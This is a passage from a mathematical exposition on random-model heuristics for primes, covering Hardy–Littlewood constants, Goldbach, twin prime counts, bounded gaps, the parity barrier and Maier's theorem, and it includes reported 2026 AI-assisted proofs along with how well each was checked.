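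(1 + 1)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/16)(1 − 1/36)…

which is 2 · 3/4 · 15/16 · 35/36 and so on, the ratios in the table. The two routes agree because they use the same information, namely that primes are spread evenly over the remainders open to them. One route turns this into probabilities of escape, and the other into heights of peaks.

The circle method shows more clearly what a proof would still require. Hardy and Littlewood cut the circle into arcs, each around one fraction, and replaced the sum on each arc by its approximate value. They then had to show that the total error was small. They did this for sums of three primes by assuming a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis for a wider family of functions, which gave a conditional proof that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. For sums of two primes, their best bound on the error was too large by a factor of roughly n^(1/4),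 even assuming the full hypothesis. Essentially the same analysis applies to prime pairs.

Hardy and Littlewood called the part of the memoir about prime pairs and longer patterns "frankly conjectural" and reminded readers that in number theory "it is only proof that counts". For longer patterns they needed a further unproved assumption, Hypothesis X, from which they rigorously derived the general constant. Paul Stäckel had anticipated some of these formulas using a sieve, which removes the multiples of small primes and counts the numbers that remain. Hardy and Littlewood thought the main advantage of their own method, considered only as a way to produce heuristic formulas, was that it gave the constants automatically.

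### Goldbach's conjecture and the wrong constants

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. An estimate that assumes independence puts the number of such sums for an even number n at the order of n/(log n)². In a lecture on the conjecture, Hardy (1922) presented this estimate as "the a priori judgement of common sense", and added that the arithmetic form of n matters as well as its size.

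The same effect occurs for sums as for differences. If p divides n, then m and n − m are either both multiples of p or neither is, so the chance that neither is a multiple of p is higher than when p does not divide n. Hardy and Littlewood predicted that an even number n can be written as a sum of two primes in about 1.3203·n/(log n)² ways, multiplied by (p − 1)/(p − 2) for every odd prime p that divides n. This counts 3 + 7 and 7 + 3 separately. The number 30,030 = 2·3·5·7·11·13 should therefore have nearly four times as many representations as a power of 2 of similar size.

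Other people had proposed formulas before. J. J. Sylvester, in *On the Partition of an Even Number into Two Primes*, published an abstract in 1871 that aimed to measure the "probable number" of ways to split an even number. He was the first to identify the factor (p − 1)/(p − 2), but his formula was too large by a factor of 1.123. Brun's sieve argument of 1915 leads naturally to a formula with the same factor that is too large by 1.261. (Hardy and Littlewood print 1.263, a small slip.)

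We can call these constants wrong, even though nobody had proved the right one, because Hardy and Littlewood proved that if any formula of this shape holds, its constant must be 1.3203. By the prime number theorem, about N²/(2(log N)²) pairs of primes have a sum of at most N. Suppose that each even n has A·n/(log n)² representations, times the factor for its odd prime divisors. By the calculation for differences, that factor averages 1/0.6602 over the even numbers. The predicted total is then A·N²/(4·0.6602·(log N)²), which matches the true total only if A is 1.3203. Tables would not have settled the matter so easily, because over the range then available, Sylvester's formula fitted better than the correct one did without its adjustment for smaller numbers.

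The two wrong constants have a common source, which Hardy and Littlewood illustrated with the simpler problem of estimating the chance that a single large number n is prime. A composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so n is prime if no prime up to √n divides it. Multiplying the factors 1 − 1/p over those primes gives about 1.123/log n, by a theorem of Franz Mertens, where 1.123 is 2e^(−γ) and γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. Near a million this gives 8.1 percent, but the true density is 7.2 percent.

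The multiplication is exact for a fixed list of primes and large enough n, as in the example with 2, 3 and 5. It fails when the list grows with n. For example, no number below a million is a multiple of three different primes above 100, but assuming independence gives this event a positive probability. Hardy and Littlewood added that one could just as well multiply over all the primes up to n, which halves the answer. They considered this enough to show that the argument was unsatisfactory. They also remarked that "Probability is not a notion of pure mathematics, but of philosophy or physics."

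Brun's argument applies the sieve to both numbers at once, so the error factor of 1.123 enters twice, giving 1.261. Using the prime number theorem for one number and the sieve for the other would give a single factor of 1.123. Hardy and Littlewood found too little evidence to tell how Sylvester had reasoned. The calculation with ratios avoids this error because it takes the density 1/log n from a theorem and uses small primes only to compare pairs with unrelated numbers.

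Christiano and colleagues use a product of this kind in a heuristic derivation of the prime number theorem that assumes independence. They set the density of primes at x equal to the product of 1 − 1/p over all primes p below x. This relates the density at x to the density among smaller numbers, and solving the resulting recurrence gives 1/log x. The derivation reaches the correct answer even though its starting equation is off by almost half for the actual primes, for which the product is about 0.56/log x.

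### Primes among the values of polynomials

In 1962 Paul Bateman and Roger Horn extended the recipe from shifts to k different polynomials with whole-number coefficients and positive leading coefficients, none of which factorises into polynomials of lower degree. For each prime p, let ω(p) be the number of remainders of n on division by p for which p divides at least one of the polynomials' values. The correction is the same product as before, with ω(p) in place of ν(p). A polynomial of degree d takes values of about n^d, whose logarithm is about d·log n, so the estimate must also be divided by the product of the degrees. The *Bateman–Horn conjecture* is that the resulting formula is asymptotically right whenever the correction is not zero.

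If every polynomial has the form n + h, the Bateman-Horn conjecture is the prime tuple conjecture. The pair n and 2n + 1 has the same constant as twin primes, 1.3203. *The Bateman-Horn Conjecture* (Aletheia-Zomlefer, Fukshansky and Garcia, 2018) derives the formula heuristically from Cramér's model and argues that the conjecture belongs with the Riemann hypothesis among the most important unproven conjectures in number theory.

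The standard example with a higher power is n² + 1, which Hardy and Littlewood had already treated. Whether a prime p can divide n² + 1 depends on the remainder when p is divided by 4. If the remainder is 3, as for 3, 7 and 11, p never divides n² + 1, and the factor is p/(p − 1), which is above 1. If the remainder is 1, as for 5 and 13, p divides n² + 1 when n has one of two remainders on division by p, and the factor is (p − 2)/(p − 1), which is below 1. The factor at 2 is 1. The running product goes 1, 1.5, 1.125, 1.3125, 1.444, 1.323 and keeps rising and falling, whereas the product for twin primes falls steadily. The factors approach 1 so slowly that the product converges only because those above 1 offset those below, and the primes have to be taken in increasing order. The limit is about 1.3728. Since n² + 1 has degree 2, the conjecture predicts about 0.686·N/log N values of n up to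 N for which n² + 1 is prime.

The product can also reflect a relation that no single prime reveals. For example, n² − 1 equals (n − 1)(n + 1), so it is prime only when n = 2. No prime divides all its values, so none of the factors in the product is zero. But every odd prime p divides n² − 1 for two remainders of n and therefore contributes a factor (p − 2)/(p − 1), which is less than 1. No prime contributes a factor greater than 1 to balance these, and the product tends to zero. Hardy and Littlewood noted this behaviour for all quadratics that split in this way.

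### What the correction still presumes

For twin primes, the corrected estimate first sorts the numbers n up to N by their remainders on division by every prime up to some bound w. In each class where none of these primes divides n or n + 2, a proven extension of the prime number theorem gives how often n is prime and how often n + 2 is prime, but nobody has proved how often both are. Like the basic estimate, the corrected one multiplies the two frequencies, but within each class instead of over all numbers at once. It assumes that the proportional error from this step disappears in the limit as first N and then w grows. In other words, it assumes that whether n is prime has no lasting relation to whether n + 2 is prime, beyond what follows from their remainders modulo each prime.

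The same presumption appears when we correct the failed sieve. For a single number, treating divisibility by all primes up to √N as independent gives a density that is too high, and the prime number theorem shows that the correction factor is 1/1.123, or about 0.89. No theorem gives the factor for pairs, so the corrected estimate assumes it is 0.89 squared, as if the complicated dependence among large primes affected n and n + 2 separately.

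The conjectured formula is approximate. Christiano and colleagues mention further corrections that noticeably change the expected number of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100 but become negligible as N grows. The conjecture does rule out any overlooked relation that would change the constant 1.3203. It applies to a pattern that stays fixed as N increases, and does not by itself determine what happens in intervals that lengthen with N, such as those of length (log N)³, where the number of relevant small primes also keeps growing.

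## How much of what the heuristics predict has been confirmed?

The corrected formula predicts the number of twin prime pairs up to any N, so it can be tested by counting them. The table compares the counts with the prediction, which is 1.3203 times the integral of 1/(log t)² from 2 to N. Published counts go at least as far as 10¹⁸. The last column shows how large an error to expect by chance. If every n started a twin pair independently with its predicted probability, the count would typically differ from the prediction by about the square root of the count.

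| N | Twin prime pairs up to N | Corrected integral | Count minus integral | Typical chance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 8,169 | 8,248 | −79 | 91 |
| 10⁸ | 440,312 | 440,368 | −56 | 664 |
| 10¹⁰ | 27,412,679 | 27,411,417 | +1,262 | 5,236 |
| 10¹² | 1,870,585,220 | 1,870,559,867 | +25,353 | 43,250 |
| 10¹⁴ | 135,780,321,665 | 135,780,264,894 | +56,771 | 368,000 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10,304,195,697,298 | 10,304,192,554,496 | +3,142,802 | 3,210,000 |
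| 10¹⁸ | 808,675,888,577,436 | 808,675,901,493,606 | −12,916,170 | 28,400,000 |

All seven errors are smaller than the typical error, and they fall on both sides of zero. At 10¹⁸ the formula is off by less than two parts in a hundred million. It would be off by about 47 billion pairs if the constant were 1.3204 instead of 1.3203236. Cramér's uncorrected model is off by almost 200 trillion. Hardy and Littlewood published the constant decades before anyone could count twin primes up to 10¹⁰, so they can't have chosen it to fit the lower rows.

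### Primes fit their model too well

Brent found that twin primes behave more like random draws than ordinary primes do. In one test he gave each prime p the weight log p and each twin pair the weight log p·log(p + 2), then added up the weights for each group up to x. He divided the squared error of each total by its expected value under a random model. For ordinary primes, this ratio falls from 0.2 at x = 100 to 0.005 at x = 10⁸. For twins, it moves between 0.02 and 1.85 with no clear trend.

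He also divided the first ten million numbers into 1,000 equal blocks and measured the total misfit between the actual and expected counts. Under the random model, the probability of a fit as close as the one he found is 2.4×10⁻⁹⁶ for ordinary primes and 4.5×10⁻¹⁸ for twin primes. Both sequences are therefore spread more evenly than independent draws, though the difference is less extreme for twin primes. In the ten million numbers after a billion, the probability rises to 3.7 percent for twin primes but only to 2.4×10⁻³⁵ for ordinary primes.

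A formula of Bernhard Riemann's seems to explain the difference. It expresses the error in the count of primes as a sum of waves, one for each zero of the zeta function. If the Riemann hypothesis holds, every wave grows like √x, and the waves are mostly out of step. The average squared error up to X, with the primes and their powers suitably weighted, is then at most a constant times X, whereas Cramér's model predicts X·log X. Nobody knows a similar formula for twin primes, so nothing known limits their errors in this way.

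### The square-root error

The Riemann hypothesis was open from 1859 until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had worked out with the company's model Claude. He released about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note instead of a conventional paper. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, two independent groups of Lean specialists declared "full confidence" in the proof a day later.

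Lean only confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so somebody has to check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the specialists checked this and found no extra assumptions, and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, however, says that nobody outside the team had yet reported comparing the statement with the hypothesis. Alpöge admits that he does not yet understand all of the argument. The proof has passed strong formal checks but not ordinary refereeing.

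If the result stands, it confirms the prediction of Cramér's model that the error in the count of primes stays below x^(1/2+ε). The bounds on prime gaps that Cramér and later authors proved under the hypothesis also become unconditional. Six weeks earlier, 722 manuscripts by an unreleased OpenAI model included a weaker claim, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which would keep the error below about x^(7/8). IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported at the time that mathematicians had not confirmed the claims and that the level of checking varied from paper to paper. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that some of the papers were later corrected or withdrawn.

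### Patterns with a second free variable

For some patterns, mathematicians have proved the Hardy–Littlewood prediction in full, including the constant. One such pattern is four evenly spaced numbers, n, n + d, n + 2d and n + 3d, where both n and d can vary. About N²/6 of these progressions fit below N, so if their terms were prime independently of one another, about N²/(6(log N)⁴) of the progressions would consist entirely of primes. The correction for small primes multiplies this estimate by 2.858. Ben Green and Terence Tao proved in a 2010 paper that the corrected estimate is asymptotically right, and by 2012 they and Tamar Ziegler had proved the corresponding formula for progressions of every length and for many other linear patterns.

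The conjectured constant for the pattern n, n + 2, n + 6 is also 2.858, because the two products agree at every prime. The prediction for this pattern is still unproved, although the other constant now appears in a theorem.

The theorem applies only when no expression in the pattern is a fixed multiple of another plus a constant. It therefore does not cover twin primes, because n and n + 2 differ by a constant. It also does not cover Goldbach's conjecture, where the two numbers are m and N − m, because the second is −1 times the first plus a constant. The proof needs this condition because it relies on averaging out the irregularities of the primes. This can work in a progression, where n + d can still take many values after n is chosen, but not for twin primes, where choosing n fixes n + 2.

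More can also be proved when the difference is allowed to vary. Mathematicians have known since the middle of the twentieth century that Hardy and Littlewood's formula for pairs of primes n and n + h up to X is right for almost all even h up to X, meaning that the share of exceptions tends to zero. Kaisa Matomäki, Maksym Radziwiłł and Tao proved in 2019 that this holds even over the much shorter range of h up to a little more than X^(8/33). Similar theorems from the 1930s show that almost all even numbers are sums of two primes. But "almost all" theorems don't settle particular cases, so the difference 2 could be one of the exceptions.

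### Bounded gaps

The theorems for a single fixed pattern are much weaker. Cramér's model predicts that some gaps between consecutive primes are arbitrarily small compared with the average gap. Soundararajan recounts that until 2005 mathematicians knew only that infinitely many gaps are about a quarter of the average. That year, Dan Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım proved the prediction.

Their method starts from an admissible pattern of k shifts and gives every n a nonnegative weight, which is large when the numbers n + h₁, …, n + h_k have few small prime factors. It then multiplies each weight by one less than the number of primes among those k numbers, and adds up the results over all n in a range. If the total is positive, at least one n in the range has two or more primes in its pattern. If this happens in every sufficiently high range, infinitely many pairs of primes differ by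 at most the width of the pattern.

To compute the total, we need to know how evenly the primes are spread over the remainders on division by q, for q as large as possible. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem guarantees an even spread on average for q up to about √x, which is just short of what the 2005 weights need to give a fixed bound. In 2013 Yitang Zhang went slightly past √x for those q that have only small prime factors, and proved that infinitely many prime gaps are below 70 million. James Maynard then found better weights, which gave a bound of 600 using only the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem. The Polymath project, an open online collaboration, lowered this to 246, the width of the shortest admissible pattern of 50 shifts.

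The prime tuple conjecture says that any admissible pattern of 50 numbers consists entirely of primes infinitely often. Mathematicians have proved that at least two of the 50 are prime infinitely often. It follows that at least one even number up to 246 occurs infinitely often as a gap between consecutive primes, though no one has proved which.

The bound of 246 stood for twelve years, until several people claimed improvements within a single week. Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, combined the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem with newer estimates like Zhang's and reached 240, which corresponds to 49 shifts. OpenAI's *Improved short gaps between primes* credits GPT-6 Astra with a proof for 40 shifts, which gives 186. MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* (2026) lists both, along with claims by H. Zhang (not the Zhang of 2013), Kintali, and Charton and colleagues. Sharifi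 (2026), in *Prime gaps at most 182*, posted a bound of 182, also by GPT-6 Astra.

| Bound | Who | Part played by AI | Checks reported by early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | Stadlmann | none disclosed | no proof assistant |
| 240 | H. Zhang | proof credited to GPT-5.6 Sol | programs checked the finite calculations only |
| 236 | Kintali | several systems, directed by the author | author's programs checked the finite calculations only |
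| 212 | Charton and colleagues | AxiomProver wrote the Lean code | Lean, with the main analytic estimates assumed |
| 186 | OpenAI | proof credited to GPT-6 Astra | Lean, with two established estimates and separately checked numerical bounds assumed |
| 182 | Sharifi | proof credited to GPT-6 Astra | none |

According to MathWorld, no one had reported a full independent verification of any of the five bounds on its list as of 7 September. The older bound of 246 went through peer review. *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*, by Aanegola, Alfarano and Charton, describes a library of Lean proofs that AxiomProver, an AI system for formal proof, wrote and people then organized.

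Alpöge's proof reportedly extends to a generalized Riemann hypothesis, but this would not help much here. That hypothesis gives an even spread for every q up to about √x, and the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem already gives it on average over the same range.

### The parity barrier

Better information about remainders lowers the bound. The Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, that the spread stays even on average for q almost up to x, would lower it to 12, and a generalized form of the conjecture would lower it to 6. Sieve methods cannot get below 6 because of an obstacle that Atle Selberg identified in the 1940s.

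A sieve uses only counts of how many members of a set are divisible by each number d. The set of numbers with an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, contains no primes, since a prime has exactly one prime factor. But for any fixed d, close to half of all multiples of d belong to it, as if its members had been chosen by coin flips. A method that uses only these counts can't distinguish this set from one with many primes, so it can't prove that a set contains any. The same problem arises for twin primes with the set of n for which n(n + 2) has an odd number of prime factors, which contains no twin primes. Chen Jingrun's theorem that infinitely many primes p have a p + 2 with at most two prime factors illustrates this limit, since the sieve can't distinguish one factor from two.

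The heuristic avoids the barrier by assuming that whether n has an even or odd number of prime factors is unrelated to the same question for n + 2. A proof would have to establish some version of this assumption.

### Twin primes among polynomials

Will Sawin and Mark Shusterman have got past the barrier in a different number system. Quanta Magazine's *Big Question About Primes Proved in Small Number Systems* (2019) describes their theorem about polynomials whose coefficients come from a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. A polynomial counts as prime if it does not factor into polynomials of lower degree. Among polynomials of degree n with leading coefficient 1, about one in n is prime, so n takes the place of log x. A twin pair is two primes f and f + h, where h is a fixed polynomial.

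Sawin and Shusterman proved that such pairs occur at the rate the Hardy–Littlewood formula predicts, including its product over small primes. The theorem holds for fields of odd characteristic p (the smallest number of 1s that add up to 0) with more than 685,090·p² elements. For p = 3, the smallest qualifying field has 3¹⁵ elements, or about 14 million.

This theorem is the closest anyone has come to proving the corrected estimate for twins, but it may not extend to whole numbers because its proof relies on derivatives. In these fields the derivative of any p-th power is zero, so one can change a polynomial in many ways without changing its derivative, which makes it possible to track whether its number of prime factors is even or odd. Whole numbers have no derivative of this kind. Still, the theorem shows that the recipe is sound in a setting very like the original, where a hidden relation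 between f and f + h could have made it fail.

### When the table points the wrong way

The counts of twin primes are impressive, but equally long tables have suggested false conclusions. The best-known case compares π(x), the number of primes up to x, with the logarithmic integral li(x), the integral of 1/log t from 0 to x. π(x) is smaller than li(x) for every x from 2 to 10¹⁹, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the order reverses infinitely often. Nobody has found an x where this happens, although Carter Bays and Richard Hudson showed in 2000 that there is one below 1.4×10³¹⁶.

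Riemann's formula explains why the tables are so one-sided. The integral li(x) estimates the number of primes up to x plus half the number of prime squares, a third of the number of prime cubes, and so on. The count of primes alone therefore falls short of li(x) by about √x/log x, which is 24 million at 10¹⁸. The actual shortfall there is 22 million. The waves in the formula are of the same order, but a great many of them must align to cancel the shortfall. Littlewood's theorem says that for a suitably weighted count, the error sometimes reaches a constant times √x·log log log x. That last factor is about 1.3 at 10¹⁸ and still only 1.9 at 10³¹⁶, so its growth is too slow to show in a table.

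The Mertens conjecture is a similar case. Among the numbers up to x that are not divisible by any square above 1, some have an even number of prime factors and the rest have an odd number. Franz Mertens conjectured in 1897, after checking x up to 10,000, that the first count minus the second is always smaller than √x when x is above 1. Computers have since checked every x up to 10¹⁶, and once x is above 200 the difference never reaches even 0.6·√x. But Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that the difference exceeds 1.06·√x infinitely often, although no explicit counterexample has been found.

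In both cases the random model correctly predicted the eventual behaviour, which the tables did not show. If coin flips decided the sign of each term, the difference in Mertens's conjecture would almost surely pass √x infinitely often, and a random set of "primes" would almost surely cross its expected count infinitely often. The model was less accurate in the computed range. Coin flips would very probably have broken Mertens's bound long before 10¹⁶, and they give no reason for π(x) to stay below li(x). As in Brent's tests, the structure that the model leaves out keeps the errors smaller or pushes them to one side.

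The table of twin primes shows that no overlooked relation changes the constant noticeably below 10¹⁸. It can't exclude an effect that grows as slowly as log log log x, and the main reason to think there is no such effect is the heuristic itself.

### Which conjectures get counted

Christiano and colleagues estimate that more than 75 percent of Wikipedia's 105 open problems have a convincing heuristic argument. They say Cramér's random model supplies the argument for about 30 percent of the problems, and counting the expected number of solutions to an equation supplies it for about 6 percent. Most of the remaining problems involved statements too technical for non-specialists to assess. Christiano and colleagues guess that an expert could find convincing arguments for more than 90 percent of the problems.

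Even if their sense of what is convincing can be trusted, the figure measures how often the heuristics agree with conjectures, and nobody knows whether these conjectures are true. They agree partly because a number theorist who suspects a pattern will usually try a quick probabilistic estimate before publishing it, and will probably drop the idea if the estimate contradicts it. Bateman and Horn's conjecture is itself the heuristic, stated for general polynomials. A list of open problems would therefore show high agreement even if the heuristics were often wrong. It also leaves out refuted conjectures.

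Predictions made before the evidence came in give a fairer test. The constant 1.3203, the formula for four primes in progression and the prediction of very small gaps all pass it. But these cases are also somewhat selected, because mathematicians can prove a prediction only where their methods work. For pairs and longer patterns, these methods mostly need an average over many differences or a second free variable. Averaging also hides errors in the model, as averaging over all differences does for Cramér's uncorrected model.

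## What did Maier prove, and which assumption failed?

In 1985 Helmut Maier disproved a prediction of Cramér's model. The model predicts that, for any fixed λ above 2, all intervals of length (log x)^λ near x contain close to (log x)^(λ−1) primes once x is large enough. Maier proved that this is false for every such λ. The prediction fails because the effects of divisibility by small primes don't average out over these intervals, for a reason already visible in the sieve. Hardy and Littlewood had corrected for these effects in fixed patterns of primes, but number theorists expected them to average out over intervals this long.

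### Where multiplying is exact

In any 30 consecutive whole numbers, exactly eight are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Multiplying 30 by the fraction of numbers that each prime leaves gives the same count (30 × 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 = 8), because every combination of remainders on division by 2, 3 and 5 occurs exactly once among the 30 numbers.

For ten consecutive numbers the same product gives 2.67, but the actual count depends on where the ten begin. Two numbers survive from 1 to 10 (1 and 7) and four from 11 to 20. The primes follow this pattern, so in the long run half of them lie in the middle thirds of the blocks of 30.

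Multiplying is therefore exact over a full period. The period is the product of all the primes in the list, so it grows very fast as the list gets longer. To find the primes up to a million, we strike out the multiples of the 168 primes below 1,000. The product of those primes has 416 digits, so a million numbers are a negligible part of one period. Hardy showed in his 1922 lecture that with r primes, multiplying gives the count to within 2^r + r. That bound is useful for three primes, but for 168 primes it is above 10⁵⁰.

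By Mertens's theorem, the product of 1 − 1/p over all primes up to z is about e^(−γ)/log z, or 0.5615/log z. Setting z = √x gives the factor of 1.123 that Hardy and Littlewood noted. Stopping at x^0.5615 would give the right density, but the argument gives no reason to stop there. Hardy did the calculation with √x, called the result false and concluded that his assumption was illegitimate.

### A right answer from a wrong equation

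Christiano and colleagues derive the prime number theorem by setting the density of primes at x equal to the product of (1 − 1/p) over all primes p below x. They reach the right constant, even though the actual density is 1.78 times the product.

To see why, let f(x) be the density. Between x and x + h there are about f(x)·h primes, and each multiplies the product by 1 − 1/x. The product therefore shrinks by a proportion of about f(x)·h/x. If f equals the product, f shrinks by the same proportion, so 1/f grows by about h/x. Therefore 1/f(x) is log x plus a constant, and f(x) is about 1/log x.

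If f is 1.78 times the product, or any other fixed multiple of it, f still shrinks by the same proportion and the rest of the calculation is unchanged. The derivation only needs f to be proportional to the product, so the correct answer is no evidence that f equals the product, as independence implied. Yet anyone who judged the presumption of independence by its results would count this as a success.

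### Buchstab's function

The error in the multiplication depends on how long the interval is compared with the primes in the list. If we strike out the multiples of every prime up to z from the numbers 1 to z^u, with u fixed, the estimate assuming independence is that e^(−γ)·z^u/log z numbers survive. In 1937 the Soviet mathematician A. A. Buchstab showed that the true number is about ω(u)·z^u/log z, where ω is now called Buchstab's function.

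For u between 1 and 2, every survivor except 1 is a prime between z and z^u, because a composite number with no prime factor up to z is larger than z². By the prime number theorem, there are about z^u/(u·log z) such primes, so ω(u) = 1/u. For u between 2 and 3, the survivors also include products of two primes above z. Vaughan (2023) works out the formula for this range, ω(u) = (1 + log(u − 1))/u, in the lecture slides *Math 571 Maier's Theorem*. For larger u, the values of ω on each interval of length 1 follow from those on the previous interval, because the slope of u·ω(u) is ω(u − 1).

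Multiplying ω(u) by e^γ gives the ratio of the true count to the independent estimate.

| u | True count divided by independent estimate |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.187 |
| 2 | 0.891 |
| 2.5 | 1.001 |
| 2.76 | 1.010 |
| 3 | 1.005 |
| 3.47 | 0.999 |
| 4.22 | 1.0001 |

The value at u = 2 is the reciprocal of 1.123, so the error that Hardy and Littlewood pointed out is one value of Buchstab's function. The ratio then rises to a peak where (u − 1)·log(u − 1) = 1. (At the peak ω is 0.5671, but Granville and Lumley round it to 0.57 before multiplying, so they print 1.015 for the ratio.) Beyond the peak, the ratio crosses 1 at least once each time u increases by 1, but its deviations from 1 soon become tiny. Granville and Lumley note that for any interval of length z^u, wherever it starts, the deviation is at most a constant times u^(−u).

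The ratios in the table are limits for large z, and the actual ratios approach them slowly. When z is 1,000 and u is 2, 78,331 numbers survive and the product gives about 80,965, a shortfall of 3 percent compared with 11 percent in the limit.

The pattern of survivors repeats with period P, the product of the primes up to z, so the same counts apply to the z^u numbers after any multiple of P. By the prime number theorem, P is roughly e^z. If z is a third of log x, P is about the cube root of x, so there are many multiples of P near x. The interval length z^u is then a fixed fraction of (log x)^u, the scale of Cramér's prediction, but it is tiny compared with P, the length over which multiplying the factors 1 − 1/p would give an exact count.

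An interval of length z³ contains very nearly the expected number of multiples of each prime up to z, and of each product of two such primes. But a product of four primes near z is larger than the interval's length, so the interval usually contains no multiple of it. The estimate that treats divisibility by different primes as independent is accurate only if the errors from all these products cancel, and they don't cancel in an interval just after a multiple of P.

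### From survivors to primes

A heuristic argument that takes account of the survivors already conflicts with Cramér's prediction. Granville explains in *Sums of Multiplicative Functions* that all the primes near x are among the survivors, the numbers with no prime factor up to z. The density of primes among the survivors is therefore higher than 1/log x by a factor of about e^γ·log z, so an interval with S survivors should contain about S·e^γ·log z/log x primes. If S is 1 percent above its usual value, the number of primes should be too.

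This argument is Tao's advanced heuristic, where the known cause of correlation is divisibility by the small primes. Nobody can prove the conclusion for a single chosen interval, because that would require tracking the primes in a very short stretch of numbers. Maier proved it on average over a large family of intervals, which was enough for his theorem.

### The theorem

Maier proved that for any fixed λ above 1, the number of primes between x and x + (log x)^λ, divided by (log x)^(λ−1), has no limit as x grows. For each λ, this ratio exceeds some constant greater than 1 for arbitrarily large x, and falls below some constant less than 1 for arbitrarily large x.

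Vaughan states the theorem with explicit constants. For every τ above λ, the limit superior of the ratio is at least e^γ·ω(τ), and the limit inferior is at most e^γ·ω(τ).

| λ | The high values reach at least | The low values reach at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.010 | 0.929 |
| 2.5 | 1.010 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 1.005 | 0.999 |

At λ = 4 the guaranteed excess is only about one part in 10,000. The real extremes may be larger, because the stretch just after a multiple of P need not be the most unusual one in the period. Granville and Lumley say there is little evidence either way.

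Accounts differ about where the conflict with Cramér's model begins. Some start the model's prediction at λ = 2, and Vaughan's slides start it at any λ above 1. For λ between 1 and 2, the model predicts a ratio near 1 in almost all intervals, but not in all of them, since it also predicts gaps of about (log x)². At λ = 2, the ratio still isn't near 1 in every interval. An interval of length (log x)² contains log x "primes" on average, but a calculation by Granville and Lumley shows that the counts in the model range from 0 to about e·log x, or 2.7 times the average. Maier's theorem therefore contradicts the model only when λ is greater than 2.

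### Maier's matrix

The proof arranges numbers in a table. Each row is a short interval that begins just after a multiple of P, and successive rows use successive multiples. The small example below uses P = 30 and rows of ten numbers, where r is the multiple and bold type marks the primes.

| r | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 | +6 | +7 | +8 | +9 | +10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 121 | 122 | 123 | 124 | 125 | 126 | **127** | 128 | 129 | 130 |
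| 5 | **151** | 152 | 153 | 154 | 155 | 156 | **157** | 158 | 159 | 160 |
| 6 | **181** | 182 | 183 | 184 | 185 | 186 | 187 | 188 | 189 | 190 |
| 7 | **211** | 212 | 213 | 214 | 215 | 216 | 217 | 218 | 219 | 220 |

Counting primes along a single row is hard. But each column is an arithmetic progression with difference 30, and mathematicians know a good deal about primes in progressions. If the column number shares a factor greater than 1 with 30, that factor divides every entry, so the column contains no primes. Only columns 1 and 7 can contain any. Ten consecutive numbers have an average of 2.67 positions not ruled out in this way, and these rows have two, so they should contain fewer primes than usual. The four rows contain five primes, or 1.25 per row, compared with 1.83 for every ten numbers between 121 and 240 as a whole.

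In the real proof, P is the product of the primes up to a large z. There are R rows, each of length y = z^u, and they begin at the consecutive multiples of P from R·P to (2R − 1)·P. The proof counts the primes in these rows in four steps.

1. By Buchstab's theorem, about ω(u)·y/log z of the columns can contain primes.
2. Write X for R·P. There are about X/log X primes between X and 2X, and they are spread almost evenly over the φ(P) remainders that share no factor with P. Each usable column therefore contains about X/(φ(P)·log X) primes.
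3. Multiplying the number of usable columns by the primes in each, and dividing by the number of rows, gives the average number of primes per row as ω(u)·(y/log z)·(P/φ(P))/log X.
4. The fraction P/φ(P) is the reciprocal of Mertens's product, or about e^γ·log z. The average is therefore e^γ·ω(u)·y/log X.

From the density of the primes alone, we would expect y/log X primes in each row. The average row has e^γ·ω(u) times that many. At least one row must have at least the average number and at least one must have at most the average, which requires no probabilistic assumption. So if ω(u) is above e^(−γ), the interval in some row has more primes than expected, and if ω(u) is below e^(−γ), the interval in some row has fewer.

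### Getting both signs for every power

A single value of u gives an excess or a shortfall, but to prove the theorem Maier needed both for every λ. He therefore started with rows longer than the intervals he wanted.

For λ = 2.5, rows of length about (log X)^2.76 give an excess. The ratio there is 1.010, so some row has about 1 percent too many primes. When that row is cut into pieces of length (log X)^2.5, at least one piece has an excess of 1 percent or more, since the pieces can't all be below their average. The same procedure gives a shortfall with rows of length (log X)^3.47, where the ratio is 0.999. Suitable longer rows of each kind exist for every λ because ω(u) crosses e^(−γ) in every stretch of length 1.

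By the same argument, the guaranteed deviations can't grow as λ increases. Any excess in an interval of length (log x)⁴ implies at least as large an excess in some interval of length (log x)³ inside it, but not the other way round.

### Keeping the columns under control

The second step of the count is the difficult one, because it needs the primes to be evenly spread over remainders modulo P while X is still fairly small. The rows are short only if log X is not much larger than z, so X can be at most a fixed power of P. Granville notes that under the generalized Riemann hypothesis, R = P² is enough.

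Maier had no such hypothesis to use, so he relied on a 1970 theorem of Patrick Gallagher, which gives an even spread once X is a large fixed power of P, with one possible exception. Some relative of the zeta function might have a real zero extremely close to 1, called an *exceptional zero*, which would push most of the primes in the relevant range into half of the available remainders. At most one such zero can interfere at a given scale. If one makes the count unreliable for some list of primes, Vaughan shortens the list just until the zero no longer affects it, and the count for the shorter list is then reliable. The proof therefore works for arbitrarily large values of z, though perhaps not for every large z. If the proof of a generalized Riemann hypothesis reported in 2026 holds up, it would make this extra step unnecessary.

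Daniel Shiu also used the matrix to prove a positive theorem in 2000. He showed that every arithmetic progression whose first term and difference share no factor contains arbitrarily long runs of consecutive primes. For example, there are runs of a thousand consecutive primes that all end in 7.

### Almost all intervals behave

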